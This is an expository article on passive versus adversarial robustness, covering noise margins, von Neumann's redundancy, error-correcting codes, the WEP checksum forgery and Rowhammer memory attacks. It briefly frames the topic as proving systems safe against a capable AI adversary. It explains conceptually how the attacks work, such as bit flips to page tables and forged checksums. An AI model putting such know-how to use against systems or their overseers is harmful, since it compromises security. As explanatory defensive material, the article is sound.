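# Passive and adversarial robustness of engineering abstractions

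## What engineering abstractions hide, and why random disturbance leaves them intact

An engineering abstraction is a description of a system that leaves out lower-level physical detail and still predicts the behaviour of interest. A programmer treats memory as a row of cells that hold whatever the program last wrote, although each cell stores it as a small electric charge that leaks away. A mechanical engineer gives a steel shaft one position and one orientation, although the shaft is made of countless vibrating atoms. Nearly all engineering relies on such descriptions, because nobody could design a processor or a bridge atom by atom.

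Every abstraction has a regime of validity, the set of conditions (voltages, frequencies, loads, access patterns) under which its predictions are correct. Heat, radio interference and wear rarely push a well-designed system out of that regime, and engineers call such a system robust. Robustness can be passive or adversarial. An abstraction is passively robust if it fails with very low probability when disturbances come from the environment's usual distribution. It is adversarially robust if it does not fail under any disturbance that a specified adversary can choose. Many abstractions are passively robust but not adversarially robust.

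The gap matters when proving a system safe against an opponent that searches well for weaknesses, whether a human attacker or a capable AI. Such a proof is about the abstraction, so it applies to the real system only where the abstraction holds or where the proof uses a sound model, one that includes every behaviour the real system can show.

### Voltages and bits

The designers of digital logic specified its regime of validity in volts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a text for a first course in computer design, opens with a machine that does not work. The machine carries a black-and-white picture as a varying voltage, from 0 V for black to 1 V for white, through a chain of blocks that either copy the voltage or invert it. Each real block adds a small error, and the errors accumulate because every voltage between 0 and 1 V is a valid shade of grey, so later blocks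 cannot distinguish the error from the picture. If each of a thousand blocks adds 1 mV with a random sign, the errors partly cancel and the typical total is √1000 mV, about 32 mV. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is 1 V, the entire range of the signal.

Digital circuits avoid this by giving up most of the values a voltage could represent. Another MIT OpenCourseWare lecture calls this "lumping". Engineers first lump matter into circuit elements such as resistors, and then lump signal values into two, 0 and 1. The manufacturer of a gate (an elementary logic circuit) fixes four threshold voltages, two for what the gate may output and two for what it must accept as input. The classic thresholds are those Texas Instruments publishes for the 7400, a member of the 5-volt TTL (transistor–transistor logic) family.

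| Threshold | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V_OL | highest voltage a gate puts out for a 0 | 0.4 V |
| V_IL | highest voltage a gate must accept as a 0 | 0.8 V |
| V_IH | lowest voltage a gate must accept as a 1 | 2.0 V |
| V_OH | lowest voltage a gate puts out for a 1 | 2.4 V |

A gate must output at most 0.4 V (V_OL) for a 0 and at least 2.4 V (V_OH) for a 1, but it must accept any input up to 0.8 V (V_IL) as a 0 and any input from 2.0 V (V_IH) up as a 1. The 0.4 V difference in each case is the noise margin, the voltage disturbance a digital signal can absorb before the next gate may respond to the wrong value. A gate has no guaranteed output when its input is in the forbidden zone between 0.8 and 2.0 V.

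The margin would be of little use if each gate passed on the disturbance it received. Consider a buffer, a gate that repeats its input. An input of 0.8 V must produce an output of at most 0.4 V, and an input of 2.0 V must produce at least 2.4 V. The output therefore rises by at least 2.0 V while the input rises by 1.2 V, which is on average at least about 1.67 times as fast. Engineers call this ratio the gain. When the gain is above one, a voltage somewhat to either side of the switching point comes out further from it on the same side, up to the limits set by the power supply. Any input from 0 to 0.8 V produces an output between 0 and 0.4 V.

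If 0.3 V of noise is added to a 0.4 V output, the next gate receives 0.7 V, which is still a valid 0, and outputs 0.4 V or less. Every gate in the chain does the same, so errors do not build up. Resistors, capacitors and inductors alone cannot restore a signal in this way. The gate has to be active (MIT lecture slides, 2023), meaning it draws on a power supply to rebuild the signal.

All of this holds under stated conditions. For the commercial version of the gate, Texas Instruments specifies a supply between 4.75 and 5.25 V and an air temperature between 0 and 70 °C. A low output can absorb 16 mA, and each input connected to it may feed back 1.6 mA, so one output can drive at most ten inputs. The output also needs time to settle, up to 22 nanoseconds in the company's test circuit. Such limits define the regime of validity of the statement "this part computes a logic function". The company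 puts the absolute maximum for the supply at 7 V, beyond which the part may suffer permanent damage, and adds that these maximum ratings do not imply that the part will function. Between 5.25 and 7 V the chip may well be unharmed, but the company does not guarantee that its output will be correct.

MIT OpenCourseWare lists the sources of noise as voltage drops along conductors, coupling between neighbouring wires, surges when currents change, differences between one part and the next, heat, and outside electromagnetic fields. Much of this noise comes from the circuit's normal operation. According to the text, engineers cannot avoid it, but they can predict its magnitude and set the margins to suit. This is sound advice for disturbances that normal operation produces, but it does not cover those that someone could produce by deliberately arranging the circuit's activity.

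### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

Noise margins protect signals between gates, but they do not help when a gate itself produces the wrong output. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how accurate a machine can be when every part sometimes fails. He assumed that each part errs with the same fixed probability ε, independently of the state of the machine and of every other failure.

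Such errors destroy information if nothing corrects them. Suppose a one-bit memory stores its bit by passing it round a loop. Each cycle multiplies the gap between one half and the probability that the bit is correct by 1 − 2ε, so over many cycles that probability approaches that of a coin toss.

Von Neumann's remedy was a vote. Build three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs into a majority gate. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies err independently, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting gate fails with probability ε itself, so the result is wrong with probability

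η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With η = 0.1 and a perfect voting gate, one vote reduces the error to 0.028. This reduction comes from the η² term, which depends on the three inputs failing independently. If they may fail together, the bound von Neumann could give is ε + 3η, which is worse than the circuit's original error.

Repeated voting holds the error at a low level only if ε is below 1/6. At η = ½, where the signal is no better than a coin toss, the curve of η* against η has slope (3/2)(1 − 2ε). This slope is a gain and, as with noise margins, it must exceed one, which happens exactly when ε < 1/6. If ε is larger, each vote moves η closer to ½. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) gives this limit of about 0.17 alongside a later one by Evans and Schulman, who showed that no arrangement of three-input gates computes reliably once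 ε exceeds about 0.21.

Tripling the circuit at every step makes its size grow as 3 to the power of its depth, which von Neumann dismissed as impractical. His better scheme, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle represents 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on and 0 if at most 7% are. After each operation, a further layer of gates called a "restoring organ" pushes the bundle back towards all-on or all-off. With parts that fail once in 200 operations (ε = 0.005), he put the probability of a malfunction at 2.7 × 10⁻² for bundles of 1,000 wires, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 10,000 and 1.2 × 10⁻²³ for 25,000. A computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run eight hours between errors, and a quarter more wires would make it 1,600 times as reliable.

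The restoring organ depends on randomly scrambled wiring. Each majority gate takes three wires and splits its output into three, and the scrambling must spread the errors out before the next layer. Von Neumann warned that without this randomness, errors may amplify instead of cancelling. Suppose 10% of the wires are wrong. If the errors are placed at random, about 2.8% of the wires are wrong after the next layer. If an adversary places them so that two wrong wires enter the same gate, each pair outvotes one good wire and produces three wrong outputs, which raises the share to 15%.

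He acknowledged that his assumption of a constant ε was unrealistic, since a part's failure rate varies with its inputs, history and surroundings. He described what an analysis of the realistic case would require but did not attempt it.

### Rigid bodies

The same arithmetic supports mechanics. Treating a solid as a rigid body means assuming that its shape never changes, so that three numbers for position and three for orientation describe where it is. Its atoms actually jitter about their places, but a measurement of the solid's length or position is an average over all of them. The average of N independent quantities, each of which typically strays by an amount s, strays by only s/√N. A cubic centimetre of iron contains about 8.5 × 10²² atoms, so relative fluctuations of order 1/√N are a few parts in a trillion, far too small to matter in gearbox design.

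Here too, the square root depends on the atoms moving independently. A disturbance that moves all the atoms the same way does not average out, no matter how many atoms there are. The usual way to produce such a disturbance is resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up a large motion.

### The two definitions

Both kinds of robustness have a short formal statement. Let F be the set of disturbances for which the abstraction fails.

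- **Passive robustness:** if a disturbance x comes from the distribution D, then the probability that x lies in F is at most δ.
- **Adversarial robustness:** no x in the set A, the disturbances open to the adversary, lies in F.

Passive robustness does not imply adversarial robustness. Suppose a disturbance is a sequence of a hundred coin tosses, and F contains only the sequence of a hundred heads. Under fair tosses, the abstraction fails with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but an adversary who can place the coins by hand can make it fail every time. Tests with random tosses would almost certainly miss this failure, because they estimate the probability of F and cannot establish whether F is empty. The converse holds in a limited form. If an abstraction never fails on A, and the environment produces a disturbance outside A with probability at most δ, then the abstraction is passively robust at level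 δ.

The second definition needs its set A because no circuit survives even one error if an adversary may corrupt gates in any way. The adversary can flip the gate that delivers the answer. *Circuits Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Efremenko, Haeupler and colleagues, 2022) makes this observation and therefore restricts the adversary to short circuits, in which a faulty gate outputs one of its inputs. The paper constructs circuits that compute correctly under this restriction even when 1 in 51 of the gates on every path from input to output is faulty, although the circuits may be far larger than the originals.

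A failure model can also combine chance with an adversary. In *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates* (2007), faults strike at random, independently and with probability ε, and an adversary who knows the inputs and the fault locations then decides which faults do damage. One advantage is that a circuit cannot use the faults as a source of random numbers. How adversarial a failure model is thus depends on which choices the adversary controls, and a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies them.

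### A hundred wires

Suppose a wire with a noise margin of 0.4 V runs beside a hundred other wires. Every neighbour switches in each clock cycle, and its electric field raises the first wire's voltage by 4 mV if the neighbour switches high and lowers it by 4 mV if the neighbour switches low.

If the directions are random and independent, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical sum is 4 mV × √100 = 40 mV, a tenth of the 400 mV margin. To use up the whole margin, all hundred neighbours must push in the harmful direction at once, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. At a billion trials a second, the average wait is about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. For practical purposes, an engineer can therefore treat the wire's value as independent of its neighbours when the disturbance is random.

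Someone who chooses the data on the neighbouring wires can use up the whole margin in one cycle by writing a pattern that makes all hundred rise together.

The figure of 40 trillion years depends more on the wires switching independently than on how many there are. Suppose the neighbours form ten groups of ten, and the wires in a group always switch together. Then only ten groups have to switch together by chance, which happens once in 1,024 trials, or about a million times a second. Ordinary data can make wires switch together without any malice. In the usual binary code for signed numbers, 0 is all zeros and −1 is all ones, so a counter that steps from 0 to −1 raises every wire at once.

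The designer can protect the signal without relying on chance by spacing or shielding the wires so that each contributes at most 3 mV. The worst data pattern then adds 300 mV, and the signal survives. This makes the victim wire adversarially robust, with A the set of all 2¹⁰⁰ data patterns, provided that the 3 mV limit is correct and the adversary controls only the data.

### Small, independent and indifferent

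Noise is harmless in these cases because it has three properties, each of which an adversary can remove. It is small compared with the margin. Its many contributions are independent, so they mostly cancel. And when and where it occurs is unrelated to when and where it would do the most damage.

The plainest of these is that the noise is small. A slide from the University of Washington's *Paradigms underlying digital computation* lists "Voltages are huge compared to the underlying noise" among the foundations of the field. It is easy to underestimate how large the voltages must be. If the victim wire's margin is halved to 0.2 V, an error requires only 75 of the hundred neighbours to push the same way. Random data do that with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, or about 280 times a second at a billion trials a second. Halving the margin therefore cuts the expected wait for an error from 40 trillion years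 to a few thousandths of a second. An attacker who can reduce the margin, for instance by lowering the supply voltage, can rely on ordinary noise to cause errors without having to align the neighbours.

Designers often have to create independence deliberately. Intel (2026) notes in the datasheet of a current processor that traffic on the memory bus "is not random", and that some data patterns excite an electrical resonance between the chip and its package. The memory controller therefore scrambles the data into pseudo-random patterns before sending it.

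Scrambling that protects a signal against accidents may not protect it against an opponent, as operators of optical lines learned in the 1990s. A receiver on a SONET line, the standard for long-distance fibre links, recovers its clock from the changes between 0 and 1 in the data, so a long run without changes can make it lose timing. To prevent such runs, SONET equipment combined the data with a fixed pseudo-random sequence that repeats every 127 bits. This was adequate while a line interleaved the traffic of many users, none of whom filled much of it, but Internet packets gave one user long stretches of the line.

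Manchester, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (1997) worked out the consequences in *PPP over SONET/SDH* and tested them in the laboratory. In their experience, most clock circuits stay synchronised for about 80 bit periods without a change in the signal. At the line's speed of roughly 160 million bits a second, random data would produce a run of that length about once in 240 million years. But the 127-bit sequence was public, and a user could fill a packet with copies of it. For each row of the transmission frame, there was a 1 in 127 chance that the copies would line up with the original and cancel it, and the line would then carry up to 2,080 consecutive zeros. A full-sized packet spans about six rows, so about 21 packets were enough on average, and the sender could be anywhere on the internet.

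William Simpson wrote in the 1994 specification for internet traffic on these lines that the data needed no extra scrambling. In October 1997 he asked on a network operators' mailing list whether anyone had seen incidents, and described the warnings as "scare mongering". Atkinson (1997), in *Packet over SONet/SDH (POS) experience?*, replied that he knew of several in which an adversary had sent such a packet and the circuit had gone down until somebody reset it by hand. Malis and Simpson (1999), in *PPP over SONET/SDH*, added a second scrambler, whose output depends on 43 bits of internal state that start from a random value. They put the odds of deliberately disturbing the line at 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The repair left the clock circuits unchanged and made the attacker's data random again by the time they reached the fibre. It works as long as the attacker cannot learn the 43 bits.

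Indifference to weak points is the hardest of the three to notice, because nobody writes it down as an assumption. Von Neumann's computer of 2,500 tubes, multiplexed 14,000 times so that a bundle of 14,000 wires carries each signal, has about 35 million wires. With ε = 0.005, roughly 175,000 of them carry a wrong value at any moment, but the machine keeps working because the errors are spread across all the bundles. An adversary who corrupts little more than 7,000 wires in a single bundle overturns its majority, and the restoring organs then reinforce the wrong value.

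In *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs*, Anshu, Golowich and colleagues (2026) point out that if a machine computes on n bits and protects each by repeating it, errors on 1/n of the physical bits can corrupt every copy of one bit, however many copies there are. Their construction instead encodes all n bits jointly, so that no small set of physical bits holds any one of them. The resulting circuit gives the right answer even when an adversary chooses and corrupts an almost linear number of bits at every step, meaning a fraction that shrinks more slowly than any fixed negative power of the circuit's size. The input and output must also stay encoded, because an adversary could corrupt an unencoded output bit directly.

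## Error-correcting codes: random errors and chosen errors

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits flip on the way. The sender turns each message of k bits into a codeword of n bits, and the ratio k/n is the rate of the code. Coding theorists have studied both random and chosen errors since about 1950, and have proved that chosen errors require more redundancy to correct.

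### Shannon's noise and Hamming's adversary

In Claude Shannon's 1948 model, the channel flips each bit independently with probability p, and the receiver must recover the message with a probability that approaches one as codewords get longer. In Richard Hamming's 1950 model, an adversary may flip any set of up to pn bits in a codeword of length n, and the receiver must always recover the message. Shannon's requirement is a form of passive robustness, while Hamming's is adversarial robustness, with A the set of all error patterns of at most pn flips.

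Shannon found the highest rate that his channel supports, its capacity. It is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Counting error patterns explains the formula. The channel flips about pn of a codeword's n bits, and there are about 2^(nH(p)) ways to do so, so each codeword has about that many likely received words. There are 2^n words of n bits, which leaves room for about 2^(n(1 − H(p))) codewords, provided that their sets of likely received words hardly overlap.

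A small overlap does almost no harm when errors are random, but an adversary can choose errors that put the received word in it. Suppose codewords have n = 1,000 bits, noise flips each bit independently with probability p = 0.11, and two codewords differ in 150 places. Noise can confuse them only if it flips at least 75 of those 150 bits. It typically flips 16 or 17 of them, and the probability of 75 or more is about 2 × 10⁻³². An adversary who can flip any 110 bits can flip 76 of those 150, which makes the received word closer to the wrong codeword.

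In Hamming's model, any two codewords must therefore differ in more than 2pn places, since otherwise some word would lie within pn flips of both. A greedy procedure, due to Edgar Gilbert and Rom Varshamov in the 1950s, finds many codewords this far apart. It picks any word, discards every word within 2pn places of it, picks another from what remains, and repeats. Each pick discards at most about 2^(nH(2p)) words, so the resulting code has rate 1 − H(2p) or better.

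At p = 0.11, the random channel supports a rate of 0.50, while the Gilbert–Varshamov bound guarantees only 0.24 against chosen errors. The bound is still the best general guarantee for long binary codes, according to *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* (Alrabiah and Guruswami, 2026). Refinements such as *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (2026) multiply the number of codewords by a factor of order n. That adds only about log₂ n bits to the message, which has a negligible effect on the rate of a long code.

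Nobody knows the best possible rate against chosen errors, but upper bounds prove that it is below Shannon's capacity. In August 2026, two proofs slightly improved the best of these bounds, which dated from 1977. Alrabiah and Guruswami found one proof, and an OpenAI model found the other, which the company announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Barg (2026), in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, showed that the two arguments look entirely different but lead to the same basic formula, which gives the last column below.

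| Fraction of bits flipped | Random errors: capacity | Chosen errors: guaranteed rate | Chosen errors: proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

A code tuned to random errors can do much worse than the table suggests when the errors have a pattern. Concatenated codes, for example, cut the codeword into short blocks. An inner code corrects each block separately, and an outer code repairs the few blocks that still come out wrong. These codes can approach Shannon's capacity when errors are independent, but Guruswami and Smith (2010) note in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* that they "fail miserably" when errors come in long bursts. Flipping half the bits of a block destroys it, so an adversary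 who controls 11% of the bits can destroy 22% of the blocks. Random errors at the same overall rate would destroy only a few, and the outer code cannot repair more than that. Error-correcting memory has the same problem if an attacker can choose which bits flip, as in Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing nearby rows.

### Why a quarter of the bits is enough

If an adversary controls more than a quarter of the bits, no code can carry more than a few messages. The limit follows from an argument by Morris Plotkin. Suppose a code has M codewords. In each position, some number a of them have a 1 and the other M − a have a 0, so the number of pairs that differ there is a(M − a), which is at most M²/4. Over all n positions, there are at most nM²/4 differences among M(M − 1)/2 pairs. The average pair therefore differs in at most (n/2) × M/(M − 1) positions, and the closest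 pair differs in no more than that.

To correct chosen errors in a fraction p of the n bits in a codeword, every pair of codewords must differ in more than 2pn places. A binary code with M codewords can meet this condition only if M/(M − 1) > 4p. For p above 1/4, M must therefore be less than 4p/(4p − 1), however long the codewords are. At p = 0.26, a code can have at most 25 codewords, so a million transmitted bits convey less than 5 bits of message. If the same fraction of bits were flipped at random, they could convey about 173,000 bits of message. At exactly p = 1/4, the number of codewords can grow with n, but too slowly to give a positive rate. With random errors, a positive rate is possible at every p below 1/2.

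The attack behind this limit takes very little computation. In the version described by Silbak and Wichs (2025) in *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World*, the adversary sees the transmitted codeword, picks another message at random and encodes it as a decoy. There is a fair chance that the two codewords differ in at most half their bits. If they do, the adversary changes half of the differing bits, at most a quarter of all the bits, to match the decoy. The received word is then equally far from both codewords, so the decoder can only guess between them. Guruswami and Smith proved that for p above 1/4, even a channel that handles one bit at a time, with no memory of earlier bits, can defeat any given code.

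The threshold of a quarter assumes that communication goes one way. A sender who can see, without error, every bit the receiver gets can adapt to the attack. *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback* (Joshi, McMorrow and colleagues, 2025) recounts the known result for binary channels. With such feedback, the best rate against chosen errors equals Shannon's capacity when p is below (3 − √5)/4, about 0.19, and then falls linearly to zero at p = 1/3. This holds even though the adversary also sees the feedback.

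### Checksums and authentication codes

Many systems only detect errors, usually with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), and then ask for the data again. The sender treats the bits of the message as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and appends the remainder as a checksum. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the result with the checksum. A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so randomly scrambled data passes the check about once in 4.3 billion times.

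An attacker can make an altered message pass a CRC check every time, because a CRC is linear. This means that c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y), where c(x) is the checksum of x and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. A given change to a message therefore has the same effect on the checksum whatever the message contains. A simpler linear checksum, which combines a message's two halves with ⊕, behaves the same way. The message 1011 0010 has the checksum 1001. Flipping the message's fourth bit gives 1010 0010, whose checksum is 1000. Flipping the fourth bit of any eight-bit message flips the last bit of its checksum.

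WEP, the first security protocol for Wi-Fi, relied on such a checksum. The sender appended a 32-bit CRC to the message M and combined the result with a keystream, a string of pseudorandom bits generated from a secret key. The transmitted ciphertext was

C = ⟨M, c(M)⟩ ⊕ keystream.

Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001), in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, showed that encryption did not protect the checksum. An attacker who knows neither the key nor the message can change the message by a pattern Δ by replacing C with C ⊕ ⟨Δ, c(Δ)⟩. The receiver removes the keystream and finds M ⊕ Δ with a correct checksum.

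The ability to change messages also let attackers read them. They could alter the destination address of an encrypted packet so that the wireless access point decrypted it and forwarded it to a machine they controlled. They could also exploit a second checksum, inside the TCP packets that carry most internet traffic, which adds up the packet's 16-bit words. Flipping two bits in the same position of adjacent words leaves this sum unchanged only if the bits differ. The receiver acknowledges only packets whose sum is correct, so an attacker can tell whether the two bits were equal by checking for an acknowledgement. Repeating this for many positions recovers almost the whole packet.

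A nonlinear checksum would not have been enough because, as Borisov and colleagues point out, anyone who knows a message can compute any checksum that has no key. An attacker who learns the plaintext of one packet can work out its keystream and use it to encrypt a new message with a valid checksum. WEP receivers accepted this because the standard allowed senders to reuse keystreams. The researchers recommend a message authentication code, a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker should have no practical way to find the tag for a new message except by guessing.

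A random corruption passes a 32-bit CRC with probability 2⁻³², and a forger who guesses a 32-bit authentication tag succeeds with the same probability. The CRC's probability is an average over errors, so it no longer applies when an attacker chooses the error. The tag's probability still applies because it is an average over keys, which the defender picks at random.

### Lipton's secret permutation

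Richard Lipton applied the same idea to error correction in *A new approach to information theory* (1994), which proposed that the sender and receiver use a shared secret to randomize the errors. Smith (2009), in *What can cryptography do for coding theory?*, describes the scheme, which starts from an ordinary code designed for random errors. The secret consists of a random permutation of the n positions and a random mask of n bits.

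1. The sender encodes the message, shuffles the bits of the codeword according to the permutation, and combines the result with the mask using ⊕.
2. The adversary sees the transmitted word and flips up to pn bits of it.
3. The receiver removes the mask, undoes the shuffle, and decodes.

Because the mask is random, the transmitted word is equally likely to be any string of n bits, whatever the permutation is. The adversary therefore learns nothing about the permutation from it and has to choose the flips without knowing where they will end up. Undoing the permutation scatters the flips uniformly over the codeword. The adversary still controls how many bits flip but not which ones, so a code that corrects pn randomly placed errors corrects these too. The mask is needed as well as the permutation, because without it an adversary who knew the message could compare its codeword with the transmitted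 word and learn about the permutation.

At p = 0.11 the scheme raises the achievable rate from at most 0.42 to nearly 0.50, and it gives a positive rate at every p below 1/2. The decoy attack no longer works, because the adversary cannot tell which words are codewords under the secret permutation and mask.

The drawback is that the secret is much longer than the message. A random permutation of 1,000 positions takes about 8,500 bits to specify and the mask takes another 1,000, while the message has at most 500 bits. Lipton's solution was to expand a short shared seed with a pseudorandom generator, whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits. If an efficient adversary could defeat the code with the expanded seed but not with a truly random secret, the attack could be used to distinguish the two. The guarantee therefore covers only adversaries with limited computing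 power, and it assumes that secure generators exist.

It also depends on the adversary not learning the secret. An adversary who knows the permutation and the mask can choose errors as in Hamming's model, against a code that its designer chose for random errors. If that is a concatenated code, the adversary can concentrate the flips in a few blocks as before. The proof also assumes that the adversary acts only through the channel, by flipping at most pn bits of the transmitted word, so it does not cover an attacker who reads the seed from the sender's memory or tampers with the decoder.

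It also does not cover a secret that the sender uses twice. If two transmissions have the same mask, combining them with ⊕ cancels the mask and exposes the shuffled codewords. WEP had a similar weakness. Borisov and colleagues calculated that a busy access point would run out of fresh keystreams in less than half a day. Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2026) removed this restriction in *Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors*. Their codes reach Shannon's capacity with a reusable key, even against an efficient adversary who can choose messages to be encoded and words to be decoded. They build these codes from pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key.

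Codes can resist some weaker adversaries without a shared secret. Lipton called removing the secret "extremely important" in a blog post, *Strong Codes For Weak Channels* (2010). Imre Csiszár and Prakash Narayan had shown that codes can achieve Shannon's capacity if the adversary must choose the error pattern before seeing the codeword. Guruswami and Smith gave the first efficient codes for this case. The sender picks a fresh permutation and mask for each message, encodes a description of them in small blocks, and hides these blocks among the rest of the codeword. The receiver finds and decodes the blocks first, then uses the description to unscramble the rest. The adversary may know the code and the message, but must not know the sender's random choices when choosing the errors.

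### List decoding

The other way to narrow the gap is list decoding, which Peter Elias and John Wozencraft introduced in the late 1950s. The adversary may still flip any pn bits, but the decoder only has to return a short list of messages that includes the right one. Codes that can be decoded this way exist at every rate below 1 − H(p), the same limit as for random errors.

The proof also works by counting. If codewords are chosen at random at a rate of 1 − H(p) − ε, the expected number of codewords within pn flips of any given word is about 2^(−εn), and the probability of finding L of them there is at most about 2^(−εnL). The receiver might get any of 2^n words. If L is larger than 1/ε, the probabilities for all these words add up to much less than one, so most random codes have no word with L codewords within pn flips. At p = 0.11 and a rate of 0.45, ε is 0.05 and the list never needs more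 than about 20 entries. The right message stays on the list, although the decoy attack can still add a wrong one.

The receiver can then use an authentication code to pick out the right message. The sender attaches a tag to the message before encoding it, and the receiver discards every candidate whose tag is wrong. If a forgery passes with probability at most 2⁻³², the probability that any wrong message on a list of 20 passes is at most 20 × 2⁻³², or about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Smith notes that the shared key can be on the order of log n bits long, compared with more than n for a truly random permutation and mask.

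These codes are known to exist, but finding the list may take exponential time. According to Silbak and Wichs, the best binary codes with an efficient list decoder have a rate of only 0.037 near p = 1/4, where the theoretical limit is 0.188. Joshi and colleagues approach the limit efficiently if the receiver can send back a few bits without error. Guruswami and Smith do so without feedback by limiting the adversary's computing power, arguing that "natural processes may be mercurial, but are not computationally intensive". Their decoder returns a short list that almost certainly includes the right message, but the designer must set a bound on the adversary's running time in advance.

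Silbak and Wichs replace the secret key with a public hash function. The sender encodes the message together with its hash, and the receiver keeps the candidate whose hash matches. An unkeyed function was useless in WEP, where an attacker could replace the entire packet. Here the adversary can flip only a fraction p of the bits, and must find a wrong message that has the right hash and lies close enough to the received word. No efficient adversary can do this if learning with errors, a standard cryptographic problem, is hard and the message was fixed before the hash function was chosen. The code then recovers a single message at the rates of the best efficient list decoders, but only for p below 1/4. Above that, the decoy attack succeeds again, because the encoding is public and the adversary can use it to make a decoy with a valid hash.

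## Rowhammer: flipping memory bits by accessing nearby rows

Coding theory assumes that an adversary can flip bits. In a computer's main memory, a program can do this by repeatedly reading its own data, which disturbs the data stored next to it. Both this effect and the attacks that use it are called Rowhammer. Manufacturers have introduced a series of fixes since 2014, and attackers have defeated most of them.

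### Charge, refresh and the promise of separate cells

Main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. Each memory cell stores one bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, accessed through a single transistor. The cells form large grids called banks. The cells in a row, which usually hold a few kilobytes of data, share a control wire, and the cells in a column share a wire called the bitline. To read any cell, the memory controller, the circuit that sends commands to the chips, must first activate the cell's entire row. Activation raises the voltage on the row's control wire, which connects every cell in the row to its bitline and copies the row's contents into a buffer.

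The capacitors leak charge, so the controller also refreshes every row, typically once every 64 milliseconds, by reading the contents and writing them back. A bit keeps its value if its charge stays on the correct side of a threshold until the next refresh.

Programmers ignore all of this and rely on a guarantee that *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer* (Berger and Naseredini, 2026) states as "Reading or writing one memory location does not modify other locations." The guarantee is only approximately true. Each activation of a row causes small voltage fluctuations that make the cells in neighbouring rows leak charge slightly faster. One activation does no harm, and a refresh restores the lost charge.

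The trouble is that these small losses all have the same sign, so they add up instead of partly cancelling as random errors do.

In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can deliberately use up the margin. They tested 129 memory modules from 2008 to 2014 and produced errors in 110 (85%). *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the study, dates the earliest vulnerable module to 2010. Every module they tested from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. The most sensitive cells flipped after 139,000 activations of a neighbouring row between refreshes. In the worst module, one cell in 1,700 could flip, or about 5 million per gigabyte.

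Random errors are far rarer. In a 2009 study of Google's servers, Bianca Schroeder and colleagues found between 25,000 and 70,000 errors per megabit per billion hours of operation. Even the higher figure is about 0.6 errors an hour per gigabyte. At that rate, a gigabyte would take about a thousand years to accumulate 5 million random errors.

Ordinary use rarely comes near the limit. Opening and closing a row takes about 50 nanoseconds, so a bank can perform at most about 1.3 million activations in 64 milliseconds. If a program spread them at random over a bank of 32,768 rows, each row would be activated about 40 times. Even a program that keeps reading the same address usually does no harm, because the processor serves the repeated reads from its cache instead of DRAM. An attacker has to bypass the cache and concentrate the activations on a few rows.

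This passive robustness is weakening as manufacturers pack cells more tightly. Berger and Naseredini report that flipping a bit takes over a hundred thousand activations on DDR3, the memory standard of the early 2010s, and tens of thousands on modern chips. *HammerSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for the effect, cites evidence that non-malicious applications have already triggered such flips.

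A single bit flip in the right place can give an attacker's program access to all of memory. The operating system keeps page tables, which record which physical memory each program may use. If a flip changes an entry so that it points to another page table, the attacker's program can rewrite that table to grant itself this access.

### More refreshing, and refreshing at random

The obvious repair is to refresh rows more often. At 50 nanoseconds each, 139,000 activations take about 7 milliseconds, so refreshing every row nine or ten times as often would have protected even the most sensitive of Kim's modules. Newer chips would need much more frequent refreshes. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured a threshold of 12,300 activations on the most sensitive graphics card. At the measured speed, that many activations take about 0.7 milliseconds. These cards refresh each row every 32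 milliseconds, so they would have to refresh rows almost 50 times as often.

Refreshing slows memory because a bank cannot serve data while it refreshes. Researchers who developed Phoenix, an attack on DDR5 memory, measured an 8.4% slowdown when they tripled the refresh rate, according to Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*.

A cheaper method, of a kind that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2014, uses random choices that the attacker cannot predict. Suppose that after every activation the controller refreshes each neighbouring row with probability 1/1,000. A victim row then survives unless its neighbour is activated 139,000 times without a single refresh, which has probability

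(1 − 1/1,000)^139,000 ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰.

No access pattern improves these odds, because the attacker does not know when the refreshes will come. As with Richard Lipton's secret permutation, the defender supplies the randomness and does not have to assume that the disturbance is random.

The guarantee still depends on the physical threshold. At a threshold of 12,300 activations, the probability of escape rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and an attacker who keeps hammering would expect to succeed after about 12 seconds. Raising the refresh probability to 1/100 lowers the probability of escape to about 10⁻⁵⁴ but adds an extra refresh or two for every hundred activations.

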